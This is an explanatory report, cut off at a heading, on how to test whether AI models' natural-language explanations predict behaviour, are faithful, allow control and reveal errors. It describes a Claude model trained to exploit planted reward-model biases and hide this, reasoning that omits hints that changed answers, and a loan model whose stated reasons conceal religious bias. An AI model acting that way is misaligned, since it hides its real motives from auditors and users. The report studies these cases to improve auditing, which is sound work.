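# Testing whether natural-language explanations of AI models are faithful, give control and reveal errors

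## What is explained, and what an explanation can be used for

A neural network is trained rather than written line by line. Training adjusts its weights, which can number in the billions, until the network does its task well. The finished weights don't read like rules, so when a bank's model refuses a loan or a chatbot gives strange advice, the people in charge of it often cannot tell why. Researchers have built many methods to help them. The older ones mostly produce scores or pictures, such as a heat map over the words of the input. Language models have made explanations in ordinary sentences, which are more convenient, easy to produce. A language model can give reasons for its own answers and describe the inner parts and behavior of another network.

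Such an explanation can work well for one purpose and be useless for others. Most benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare methods, check whether an explanation helps a person or another model predict what the network will do. But people might also want to know whether the explanation is true, or use it to change the network's behaviour or find the cause of a mistake.

The target model is the model whose behaviour needs explaining. The explainer, which may be the target model itself, writes the explanation. The reader has to use the explanation to do something, and the judge scores the result. The reader and the judge can each be a person or a model.

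### Activations, features and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The model's internal state at each layer and token is a long list of numbers called an activation. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an introduction for general readers called *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). It compares activations to brain activity, which is also hard to decode.

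It would be convenient if each neuron, a single unit of the network, stood for one idea. Mostly this is not so, as Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) points out, and researchers look for features instead. Picture an activation as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that researchers take to stand for one concept. The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

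activation ≈ a₁ × feature₁ + a₂ × feature₂ + …

Most of the numbers a₁, a₂ and so on are zero at any given token. A feature is active where its number is not.

Finding a concept in an activation does not show that the model uses it. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, point out that a translation model may encode the grammar of a sentence but not use it when translating. Showing that a model uses a concept requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input, an activation or the weights and observing what happens. A changed input, such as the same loan application with a different age, is called a counterfactual.

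Steering is an intervention on activations. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, for instance, take pairs of contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest replies, and subtract the activations for one from the activations for the other. The difference is a direction v. While the model writes, they add it to the activation h at one layer:

h → h + αv

This is meant to push the model towards honesty, and α sets how hard.

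### Four kinds of explanation

One model can supply an example of each kind. In 2025 Anthropic taught a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the false claim that reward models, the automatic graders used in training, share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit these biases and never to admit it. The resulting model adds chocolate to omelettes and sushi. Because the researchers created this fault, they know the real reason for it, which is to get a high score.

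A self-explanation is the target model's own account of why it gave one particular answer. For example, when an auditor asked why the sushi had chocolate in it, the model answered vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. The reasoning that many models write out before an answer is also a self-explanation, as is a counterfactual if the model supplies it. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), Llama 2 rejected a candidate for a senior software job. Asked for the smallest edit to the résumé that would change its answer to yes, it replaced a biology degree with one in computer science. When given the edited résumé in a fresh session, it answered yes.

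A component label describes a neuron or feature in a few words. The explainer usually looks at the texts on which the component is most active and notes what they have in common. Anthropic's auditors found a feature in the chocolate model that was most active on passages about flaws in reward models, so "reward-model biases" would be a fair label. Models can write labels in bulk. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) mentions a project that produced one for every neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL, far too many for people to check. A label describes what the component does across all inputs, so a correct label can still be irrelevant to a particular output, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. The researchers had to switch the reward-model features on and off to show that they caused the model to add chocolate.

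An activation description is free text about a single activation, written by a model that has learned to produce such text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. When the researchers applied an NLA to the chocolate model's recipes, some descriptions labelled the behaviour as a case of "known reward model biases", which the model had learned to hide. NLAs also confabulate, making fluent but baseless claims such as quotations of phrases that never appeared in the input.

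An activation oracle answers questions about a target model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the target model must hint at the word "tree" without writing it, and the oracle reveals the word from the target's activations. Both methods describe the model's state at particular points in the text, but neither establishes on its own what the model then does with that state.

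An audit report describes what is wrong with a whole model and what caused it, often something in its training. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent, a language model with tools for chatting with the target, analysing data and inspecting the target's features. In one run, the agent hypothesised that the target over-recommends bottled water, then confirmed this by testing it. Anthropic has also released a long report by such an agent on the chocolate model. The report attributes the model's quirks to fabricated training material and lists 139 of them, including chocolate in savoury recipes, although only 52 were planted. The agent had found the fictional research on reward models, but then made it part of a much larger theory that also included invented facts about beekeeping and sewing. Whoever sets the test has to decide beforehand how much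 credit such an explanation deserves, which is not obvious.

### Four uses and what each test needs

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed judging an explanation by the task it serves, for example by whether people who have it find more errors. By this standard, the four uses need separate definitions.

| Use | What the reader must do | What counts as success | Ground truth the test needs |
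|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Guess the target model's answers to new inputs | Better guesses with the explanation than without it | The target model's actual answers |
| Faithfulness | Work out what should change the answer, and what should not, if the explanation is true | The factors it names did produce the behaviour, and no important one is missing | Evidence about the process itself, from interventions or from a mechanism the tester built in |
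| Controllability | Choose a change to the input, the activations or the weights | The behaviour shifts as intended and little else does | The target model's behaviour before and after, on the intended cases and on others |
| Error diagnosis | Name the fault and its cause | The named cause is the real one | A planted fault, or a cause that a repair has confirmed |

Prediction is the easiest use to test, because anyone who can run the target model can collect its answers and compare them with the predictions. An explanation's score on this test is called its simulatability.

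Faithfulness is hard to test. Madsen and colleagues call its ground truth inaccessible, because the models are too complex for people to analyse by hand. Free-text explanations add to the difficulty. If an explanation highlights certain words of the input, a tester can delete those words and see whether the answer changes, but there is no equally simple test for a paragraph of reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes a common workaround in which testers insert a word into the input and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions the word. The thesis also warns that training models to do well on such measures does not necessarily make their explanations match the internal computation. A good score on one of these tests means that one particular check did not show the explanation to be unfaithful.

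The facts needed to test controllability are easy to collect, but the tester has to decide what "little else" covers. For example, making a model approve everyone brings its refusal rate to zero, but may also change decisions the tester wanted to keep. The tester also needs a comparison with changes chosen without the explanation, because a large enough change in almost any direction will alter a model's behaviour somehow. For this reason, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an NLA description and turned the edit into a steering direction, they compared it with a random direction.

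Testing whether an explanation can diagnose an error requires knowing the error's cause, so much of the work uses planted faults, which researchers deliberately train into a model. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with planted faults. When a fault arises naturally, researchers first have to find its cause and then show that removing the cause removes the fault.

### A loan model that turns down the young

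Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, and the model rejects young applicants. The explainer gets this slightly wrong and writes that the model rejects applicants who are new to their jobs.

A reader can use the explanation to predict most of the model's decisions correctly, because young applicants are mostly new in their jobs. The predictions fail only for exceptions, such as a fifty-year-old who changed employers last month. The explanation is still false, because the model continues to refuse a rejected application when only the time in the job is increased, but approves it when only the age is raised.

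The explanation also doesn't help anyone change what the model does. If the bank removes the question about employment from its form, the model will keep refusing the same people. An engineer who tries to fix the model will search the training data for loans that went bad soon after a change of job, when the problem is how the data represent age. That search might waste a few weeks. It would be worse if the engineer found some of these loans, removed them and concluded that the model was fixed.

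Something close to this happens with real models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one application and approved the other, but its reasoning never cited religion as a factor. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejected application and as outweighed by good credit in the approved one.

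An explanation can also be useful for auditing a model but of little use for predicting its decisions. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. "Religion affects the decision" is therefore true of this model, and an auditor would want to know it, but it would hardly improve anyone's guesses about who gets a loan.

According to Mills and colleagues, an explanation that was both totally faithful and complete would allow accurate prediction, so accurate prediction is a necessary condition for having both. It is not a sufficient condition, as the loan example shows. A true explanation can also fail a prediction test if the influence it describes is minor. Nor does a true explanation guarantee control over the model. A bank that knows its model relies on age may delete the date of birth, but the year of graduation may have the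 same effect on the model's decisions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation differently, as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This report calls that prediction. How much the difference matters depends on the test inputs. If they include young applicants with long service and older ones who have just started, the false explanation will predict badly and the two definitions will mostly agree. If they are a random sample of applicants, the false explanation will predict well enough that the definitions often disagree.

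### Faithful and merely plausible

Researchers can also score an explanation by asking people whether it sounds right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

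A panel judging explanations of the loan model could easily prefer the false one, because "new in their job" sounds like prudent banking and "young" sounds like discrimination. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a criminal court judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome there. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments on credit decisions and other tasks in which unfaithful explanations could hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

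An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

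This matters more for language models than it did for heat maps, because language models are best at producing fluent, reasonable-sounding text. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as something the explainer has an incentive to produce and calls its pursuit an ethical issue. Sometimes, though, the stated reason is not even plausible. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models on real mortgage applications, discusses models that give "Other", a reason nobody can check against the application or contest, more often when refusing applicants from minority neighbourhoods.

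Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring how faithful an explanation method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, rather than requiring perfect faithfulness. An explanation approximates what the model does and so loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. For the loan model, their proposal would mean reporting separately on applicants whose age and time in the job suggest different decisions, since those cases can expose the false explanation.

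## Testing whether an explanation helps predict behaviour

A prediction test compares two sets of guesses about the target model, one made with the explanation and one made without it. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Put questions to the target model and record its answers.
2. Get an explanation of each answer, from the target model itself or from another explainer.
3. Choose new inputs, often counterfactuals, and record the target model's answers to those too.
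4. Show a reader an original question, the target model's answer to it and one new input, and ask what the target model will answer this time.
5. Ask again with the explanation added and everything else unchanged.
6. Check both predictions against the recorded answer, and compare the reader's accuracy with and without explanations over many cases.

The reader has to predict the target model's answer even when that answer is wrong. Most readers in recent studies are language models, because people are slow and expensive. (Researchers score labels for neurons in a similar way, which a later section covers.)

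Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured the effect of an explanation by subtracting one accuracy from the other. This difference is the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides it by the largest gain that was possible, which gives the normalised simulatability gain:

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

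Suppose a reader predicts what the bank's loan model will do with 100 new applications. The reader gets 70 right without the explanation and 90 right with it, a gain of 20 percentage points. The explanation reduced the reader's errors from 30 to 10, so the normalised gain is 20/30, or 67%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse.

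*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) extended counterfactual tests to free-text explanations but left out the run without explanations, measuring accuracy only when the reader had the explanation. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country and bacon is pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it is not. Overall, predictions based on the explanations were right about 80% of the time on yes/no questions, but a reader who assumed that GPT-4 answers correctly might have done about as well.

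### ALMANACS and its null result

ALMANACS, a benchmark that Mills and colleagues released in 2023, rules out many of the ways a reader could predict the target model's answers without understanding the model. It consists of yes/no questions on twelve safety-related topics, such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and power seeking. The questions have no objectively right answer. If they were about calculus, an explanation could just teach the reader calculus, which would help it predict any model that is good at calculus.

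Each topic has 15 templates, which are short scenarios with five blanks and 15 possible phrases for each blank. Each template yields 500 training questions and 50 test questions. The training questions use only some of the phrases, so the test questions contain phrases that appear in none of the reader's examples. Mills and colleagues included unseen phrases because a reader can often predict familiar cases by interpolating between known answers.

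The reader is GPT-4. For each test question it receives the ten most similar training questions, the target model's answers to them and an explanation of each answer. It then predicts the probability that the target model will say yes. The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probability p is from the real one, y:

KL = y log(y/p) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − p))

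A perfect prediction scores zero. With natural logarithms, a reader who predicts 60% when the real probability is 80% scores about 0.09.

Without explanations, GPT-4's predictions had an average error of 0.10 for one target model and 0.08 for the other. Mills and colleagues then tried four kinds of explanation: the target model's own reasons, contrasting examples that got a different answer, and two kinds of list of the most important words. The average errors stayed between 0.08 and 0.10, though the effects were larger on some topics. Contrasting examples cut the error on sycophancy questions from 0.19 to 0.15 for one target, while the other target's own reasons raised it from 0.12 to 0.27 on questions about situational awareness. No method reliably beat the control without explanations. Even logistic regression, a simple statistical method that used no explanations, had average errors of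 0.11 and 0.09.

A null result like this might arise because GPT-4 can't use explanations, so Mills and colleagues checked whether it can use a good one. They replaced the target model with a formula that weighs five scores, one for each blank, and wrote explanations of it by hand. A vague explanation cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and one that gave the actual weights cut it to 0.16. They also had ten people spend 40 hours each on the same kind of prediction. Explanations didn't improve people's predictions overall either, although some helped with the hiring questions, where GPT-4 gained nothing. GPT-4 predicted better than people on almost every task.

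The reader therefore seems to have been good enough. But the target models were small models from 2023, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the result may partly reflect how badly such models explain themselves.

### Positive results from 2026

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues) found that self-explanations helped readers predict the behaviour of all 18 models tested. The models ranged from the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were leading models when the study came out in early 2026. Five language models served as the readers. The test uses 7,000 pairs of questions from seven public data sets on subjects such as heart disease, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In most of the data sets, both questions in a pair are real records that differ in at most two features.

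The normalised gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the highest was for Gemma 3 4B, a small model. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no such trend among the proprietary models. For Qwen 3 32B, the readers' average accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%, a normalised gain of 35.6%. A gain of 100% was impossible because the model sometimes answers the same question differently on different occasions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates that a reader who always knew this model's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8%, so the gain from its explanations was a little under half of what was attainable.

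To test whether any sensible explanation would help as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The target model's own explanation was more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside explainer was the stronger model. This is evidence that self-explanations contain privileged information, meaning facts about the target model that an outsider cannot work out from its inputs and answers. The target may be able to inspect its own reasoning, or it may just have learned some facts about itself in training.

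But the outside explanations kept about nine tenths of the gain. For the GPT-5 family, they scored 31.7%, against 35.9% for self-explanations. Another model that saw the same question and gave the same answer could have supplied most of what helped the readers.

The averages also hide some bad failures. For 5 to 15% of the pairs, depending on the target model, all five readers predicted wrongly even with the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

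*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls such explanations highly misleading. That label seems too strong in general, because the count can include cases where the readers would have been wrong even without the explanation. Hase and Potts (2026) use a better definition in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They call an explanation actively harmful only if the reader predicts correctly from the original answer alone but wrongly when it also sees the explanation.

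*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Reading the explanations raised a weaker model's prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15.

Twenty-eight people then read GPT-4's explanations, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly fifteen more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

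This is worrying for anyone who wants to show explanations to users. It also casts some doubt on benchmarks that use models as readers, since the model reader's yes/no predictions matched the human ones only about 60% of the time. The human study was small, but a benchmark meant to measure how well explanations help people should include at least some human participants.

The other study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, is about questions on short Wikipedia passages. It compares the target model's own reasons with verbalised feature attributions. Here a separate method changes parts of the passage to find which ones most influenced the answer, and a template turns the result into a sentence. The gains are in the percentage of predictions that matched the target's answer exactly:

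| Explanation given to the reader | Gain across three target models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential words, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Reason written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

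Fluency evidently didn't matter much. Step-by-step reasoning seemed to help the reader most, but most of that help was information about the passage. Hong and Roth tested this by giving the reader one model's reasoning and asking it to predict a different model. Reasoning by Llama 3 8B improved predictions of Llama itself by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models by 18.2 points on average. In contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that the short explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users helped more than their reasoning traces, which were about five times as long.

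### Why the result changed after ALMANACS

The two main tests differ in almost every respect, so comparing their results doesn't establish that models have become better at explaining themselves, although they may have.

| | Mills and colleagues | *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* |
|---|---|---|
| Target models | Two, with 3 and 7 billion parameters | 18, from 0.6 billion parameters up to leading models |
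| Questions | Invented scenarios with no right answer | Mostly real records in medicine and business |
| What the reader sees without explanations | Ten similar questions and the answers to them | One similar question and the answer to it |
| New inputs | New phrases and combinations across five blanks | Mostly at most two features changed |
| Prediction | Probability of "yes" | One of two answers |

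Neither study tried the other's settings, so we don't know exactly how much each difference contributes. Better target models probably don't account for the whole gap in results. Qwen 3 0.6B is newer than both ALMANACS targets but far smaller, and its explanations still gave a normalised gain of 11%.

The amount of information in the control condition probably matters more. Ten examples with answers already reveal a lot about a model's habits, so an explanation has much less to add than it would after a single example.

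The subject also seems to matter. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the average normalised gain was 43% on diabetes records but only 6% on moral dilemmas, where all the Gemma 3 models had negative scores and Gemma 3 12B reached −30%. ALMANACS includes many similar dilemmas. The two results might look much more alike if ALMANACS had used diabetes records, or if the later study had used only moral dilemmas.

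### How far to move from the original question

Testers will usually find a larger effect if they choose new inputs close to the original. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that, with Qwen 3 32B as the target, the normalised gain fell steadily as the permitted difference rose from one feature to three and then five. This makes sense because an explanation of one decision mostly covers the factors that mattered in that case.

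Distant questions also bring in facts that the explanation doesn't cover. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea and concludes that the hummingbird is heavier. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the reader has to know what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, so a wrong prediction would be only weak evidence against the explanation.

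A new question can also be too similar to the original. If it is almost a paraphrase, the reader can repeat the original answer and be right without any explanation. Several of Hong and Roth's participants did this. Tests that change only one feature at a time also cannot show whether the explanation captures how features interact.

Readers also have their own biases. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, readers without explanations wrongly predicted a change in 17–39% of cases where the target's answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to 12–20%. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from making readers less inclined to predict a change. A benchmark should report the score from always predicting that the answer will stay the same, to show how much better the reader does.

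Who writes the new questions also matters. Chen and colleagues had language models write them to fit each explanation. For the general-knowledge task, over 40% of the questions had answers that could not be predicted from the explanation, and the accuracy score leaves these out. An explanation could therefore score well even if it only helped predict answers to a few easy questions. To detect this, Chen and colleagues also measure generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions whose answers can be predicted from the explanation. For example, "Humans do not eat meat" helps predict answers to a more varied set of questions than "Muslims do not eat pork".

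Hase and Potts show how much the choice of input change can affect a result. They trained models to write reasoning that helps a reader predict the models' answers. When the change removed a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, the training improved the reader's score by 35 points. On more general changes, such as asking the same question about something else, it improved accuracy by 2 points. The two scores are calculated differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

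The changes in all these tests come from data sets, templates or general-purpose prompts. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from odd behaviour in real conversations. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigator model renamed the function's parameters from max and min to a and b, the error rate fell to 1 in 30. The reader sees such a conversation and a proposed edit, and judges whether the edit will change the behaviour.

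An edit counts as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed it by at most 15. The ineffective edits are good distractors because the investigator thought each was worth trying. Three tools for reading activations, including an NLA and activation oracles, gave the reader no advantage over the conversation alone. Their output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other.

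### Explanations that give the answer away

If an explanation of a loan decision is "the model refused because the applicant is young", a reader can predict that decision from the word "refused" alone. Researchers call this leakage. A correct prediction made this way doesn't show whether the stated reason is true.

Leakage is hard to avoid when the reader predicts the very answer that the explanation is about. Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time in a data set of common-sense questions and 97% of the time in one on logical inference. They didn't consider this a fault in an explanation, but they wanted to know what the rest of it contributes. So they added a run in which the reader sees the explanation without the question. If the reader still predicts correctly, they count the explanation as leaking. They then work out the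 gain separately for the two groups and take the plain average:

leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among the others)

If 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 10 points in their group, while the other ten lower it by 10 points, the ordinary gain is 8 points but the adjusted score is zero. Real results can show a similar gap. On the common-sense questions, one model's explanations let the reader predict 92.3% of answers, compared with 90.1% for explanations written by people, but the adjusted score was −1.3 for the model and 14.7 for the people. Human raters didn't correct for leakage either. Their ratings were more strongly linked to leakage than to the other two prediction measures that Hase and colleagues examined.

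Testing on new inputs removes most of the leakage, because the explanation was written for a different question. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the reader also knows the original answer in both runs, so an explanation that only repeats it gives the reader no new information.

An explanation can still leak some of the answer when the two questions share material. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the target model's reasoning already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. The new question is when that office was founded, and the target declined to answer it. The reader guessed a date before seeing the reasoning and predicted correctly afterwards, but the reasoning had largely given away the answer.

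### What the reader already knows

A capable reader can often predict another model's answers by doing the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, studied this with text classifiers, such as one that sorts short biographies by occupation. The classifier was wrong in half of their test cases, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score 50%. Readers who saw only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several data sets. They must therefore have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes themselves, so different models evidently tend to err on the same cases.

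This means an explanation can add little. For dentists, one method described what the classifier had learned with words like "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a sign that someone is not a dentist. The readers' average score was 71.2% with either method, although the first description is obviously more helpful to a person. The gains from explanations were clearest on a hard task with easily confused labels, such as anger and annoyance, where readers did less well by themselves.

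Poché and colleagues show that leakage returns if researchers try to solve this problem by hiding the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0" and the reader has to learn from the explanations what it means. They invented a deliberately useless method whose explanation for Class 0 is "surgeon". It beat every real method, although it contains no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including it, or something similar, in any test with hidden names.

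Other remedies change which questions are asked. ALMANACS avoids questions with right answers. In their tests with general changes, Hase and Potts keep only new questions on which the reader and the target model disagree, so the reader cannot succeed by giving its own answer. Poché and colleagues advise testers to include extra cases in which the target model is wrong. These choices make it easier to detect differences between explanations, but the resulting scores describe surprising cases and don't measure how much the explanations help in everyday use.

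A good explanation can lose a point because of what the reader knows. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that explains an answer with "omnivores can use chopsticks". A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. If the model has the false belief that pigs are not omnivores, it will answer no, and the explanation will lose a point even though the model's answers are consistent with it. Chen and colleagues accept this error because checking the model's beliefs about every new question would take too long.

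### False reasons that predict well

Even a test that handles all of this carefully can give a false explanation a high score. Suppose the reader of the 100 loan applications had the false explanation, which says the model uses time in the job when it uses age instead. The two factors suggest the same decision for 90 of the applicants, so a reader who trusts the explanation gets those 90 right and the other ten wrong. This gives the 67% score computed earlier, almost twice the best score in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*.

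Researchers disagree about whether a predictive gain can count as faithfulness, as the next section discusses. Testing on different applicants would at least expose this explanation. If age and time in the job implied opposite decisions for half of the hundred applicants, the reader would get 50 right with the explanation. Assuming the reader still got 70 right without it, the normalised gain would be −67%. But a tester would have to suspect that age is the real reason before thinking to collect such applicants, and a score of +67% gives no reason to suspect it.

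## Testing whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Changing a refused applicant's details shows that the loan model's explanation, that it refuses people who are new in their jobs, is false. The model still refuses the applicant when their time in the job is increased, but approves them when their age is raised.

In most tests of faithfulness, the tester changes something the explanation mentions, or something it leaves out, and checks whether the model's answer changes as the explanation implies. If changing a factor the explanation mentions has no effect, the model may have made up that reason. An explanation is incomplete if it leaves out a factor that has a large effect on the answer, but researchers disagree about whether that makes it unfaithful.

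Changing one factor at a time can mislead. Suppose an applicant is young and deep in debt, and either would be enough for a refusal. Raising the age alone doesn't change the decision, although the explanation "because the applicant is young" is true. It helps to record the probability of a refusal as well as the decision, and to change factors together as well as separately.

### Hints that go unmentioned

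In the best-known test, the tester introduces a factor that the model's explanation might omit. The model answers a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different option. If it switches to the hinted option, a judge checks whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023, with hints such as a user's suggested answer or a series of worked examples whose answer is always (A). *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) continued this work.

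*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) repeated the test on three small models. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, another gave an answer in the question's metadata, and a third marked an answer with black squares. When the models switched to the hinted answer, their reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time, and almost always for the metadata and black-square hints. With two larger models, the omission rate was as low as 65% on one data set.

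The judge, a language model, performed poorly. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These errors largely cancel out in the total. If the sample that people checked was typical, real mentions were about 1.16 times as common as the judge reported (0.36 ÷ 0.31), so a reported omission rate of 80% would really be about 77%. But the judge's verdicts on individual explanations are unreliable, so using them case by case would require a better judge.

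Zaman and Srivastava accept that the omissions happen but think that researchers misread them. An explanation squeezes a huge computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out, and an incomplete explanation may still be true as far as it goes. To support this, they had the models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint:

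faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts in which the model switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its attempts will mention it at least once in sixteen attempts about 90% of the time, but a user normally sees only one explanation. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the score hardly rose for the other two hints in the small models, which they would not expect if mentions were random. But a model that mentions a hint in 0.5% of its attempts will mention it at least once in sixteen only about 8% of the time, so the curves may be flat because mentions of those hints were very rare.

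Their better argument uses causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model receives question x and reasoning c. Let x′ be the question with the hint added, and c′ the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint.

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

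Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning the model wrote with it raises the probability to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points. Zaman and Srivastava measured these effects in cases where the reasoning never mentions the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three data sets.

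So the reasoning partly influenced the answer and was not just a story that the model added afterwards, but it still isn't a good explanation. It argues for option B without revealing that it does so because of a professor. Someone auditing the model for deference to authority would learn nothing from it. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raise a fairer excuse for some omissions. A model may not recognise the hint as a hint, in which case it can hardly report it.

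### Inserted words and rebuilt inputs

Real users rarely mark answers with black squares. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova and colleagues instead trained a helper model to insert ordinary words into the input until the tested model's answer changed. The explanation of the new answer fails if it doesn't mention the inserted words. For instance, a tester might add "part-time" before "nurse" in a loan application. If the model now rejects the application and gives the applicant's debts as the reason, its explanation has left out the word that changed the decision.

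Failing this test doesn't prove that the explanation is false. Parcalabescu and Frank note that an insertion can shift the model's focus to another part of the input, so the debts may really have become decisive. The original test also looked for the exact words inserted, so a paraphrase such as "works reduced hours" would count as a failure, while an explanation that copied out the whole application would always pass.

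Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs from the reasons in the model's explanations and checked whether the model still gave the same answer, as it should if those reasons were enough. Up to 14% of explanations failed on a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, compared with up to 40% on one about which of two sentences defies common sense. The insertion test showed no such gap on the same data. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the gap to the rules for building the new inputs, which are specific to each data set.

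They illustrate the test with a toy example. A model accepts that "3! = 2×3" follows from "3! = 1×2×3", and its stated reason is that 1×2×3 means 2×3. The rebuilt question is whether "2×3 = x" follows from "1×2×3 = x", and the model answers that it can't tell because x is undefined. The explanation therefore fails the test, even though the reason was fine and rebuilding the question caused the failure.

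### Changing whole concepts

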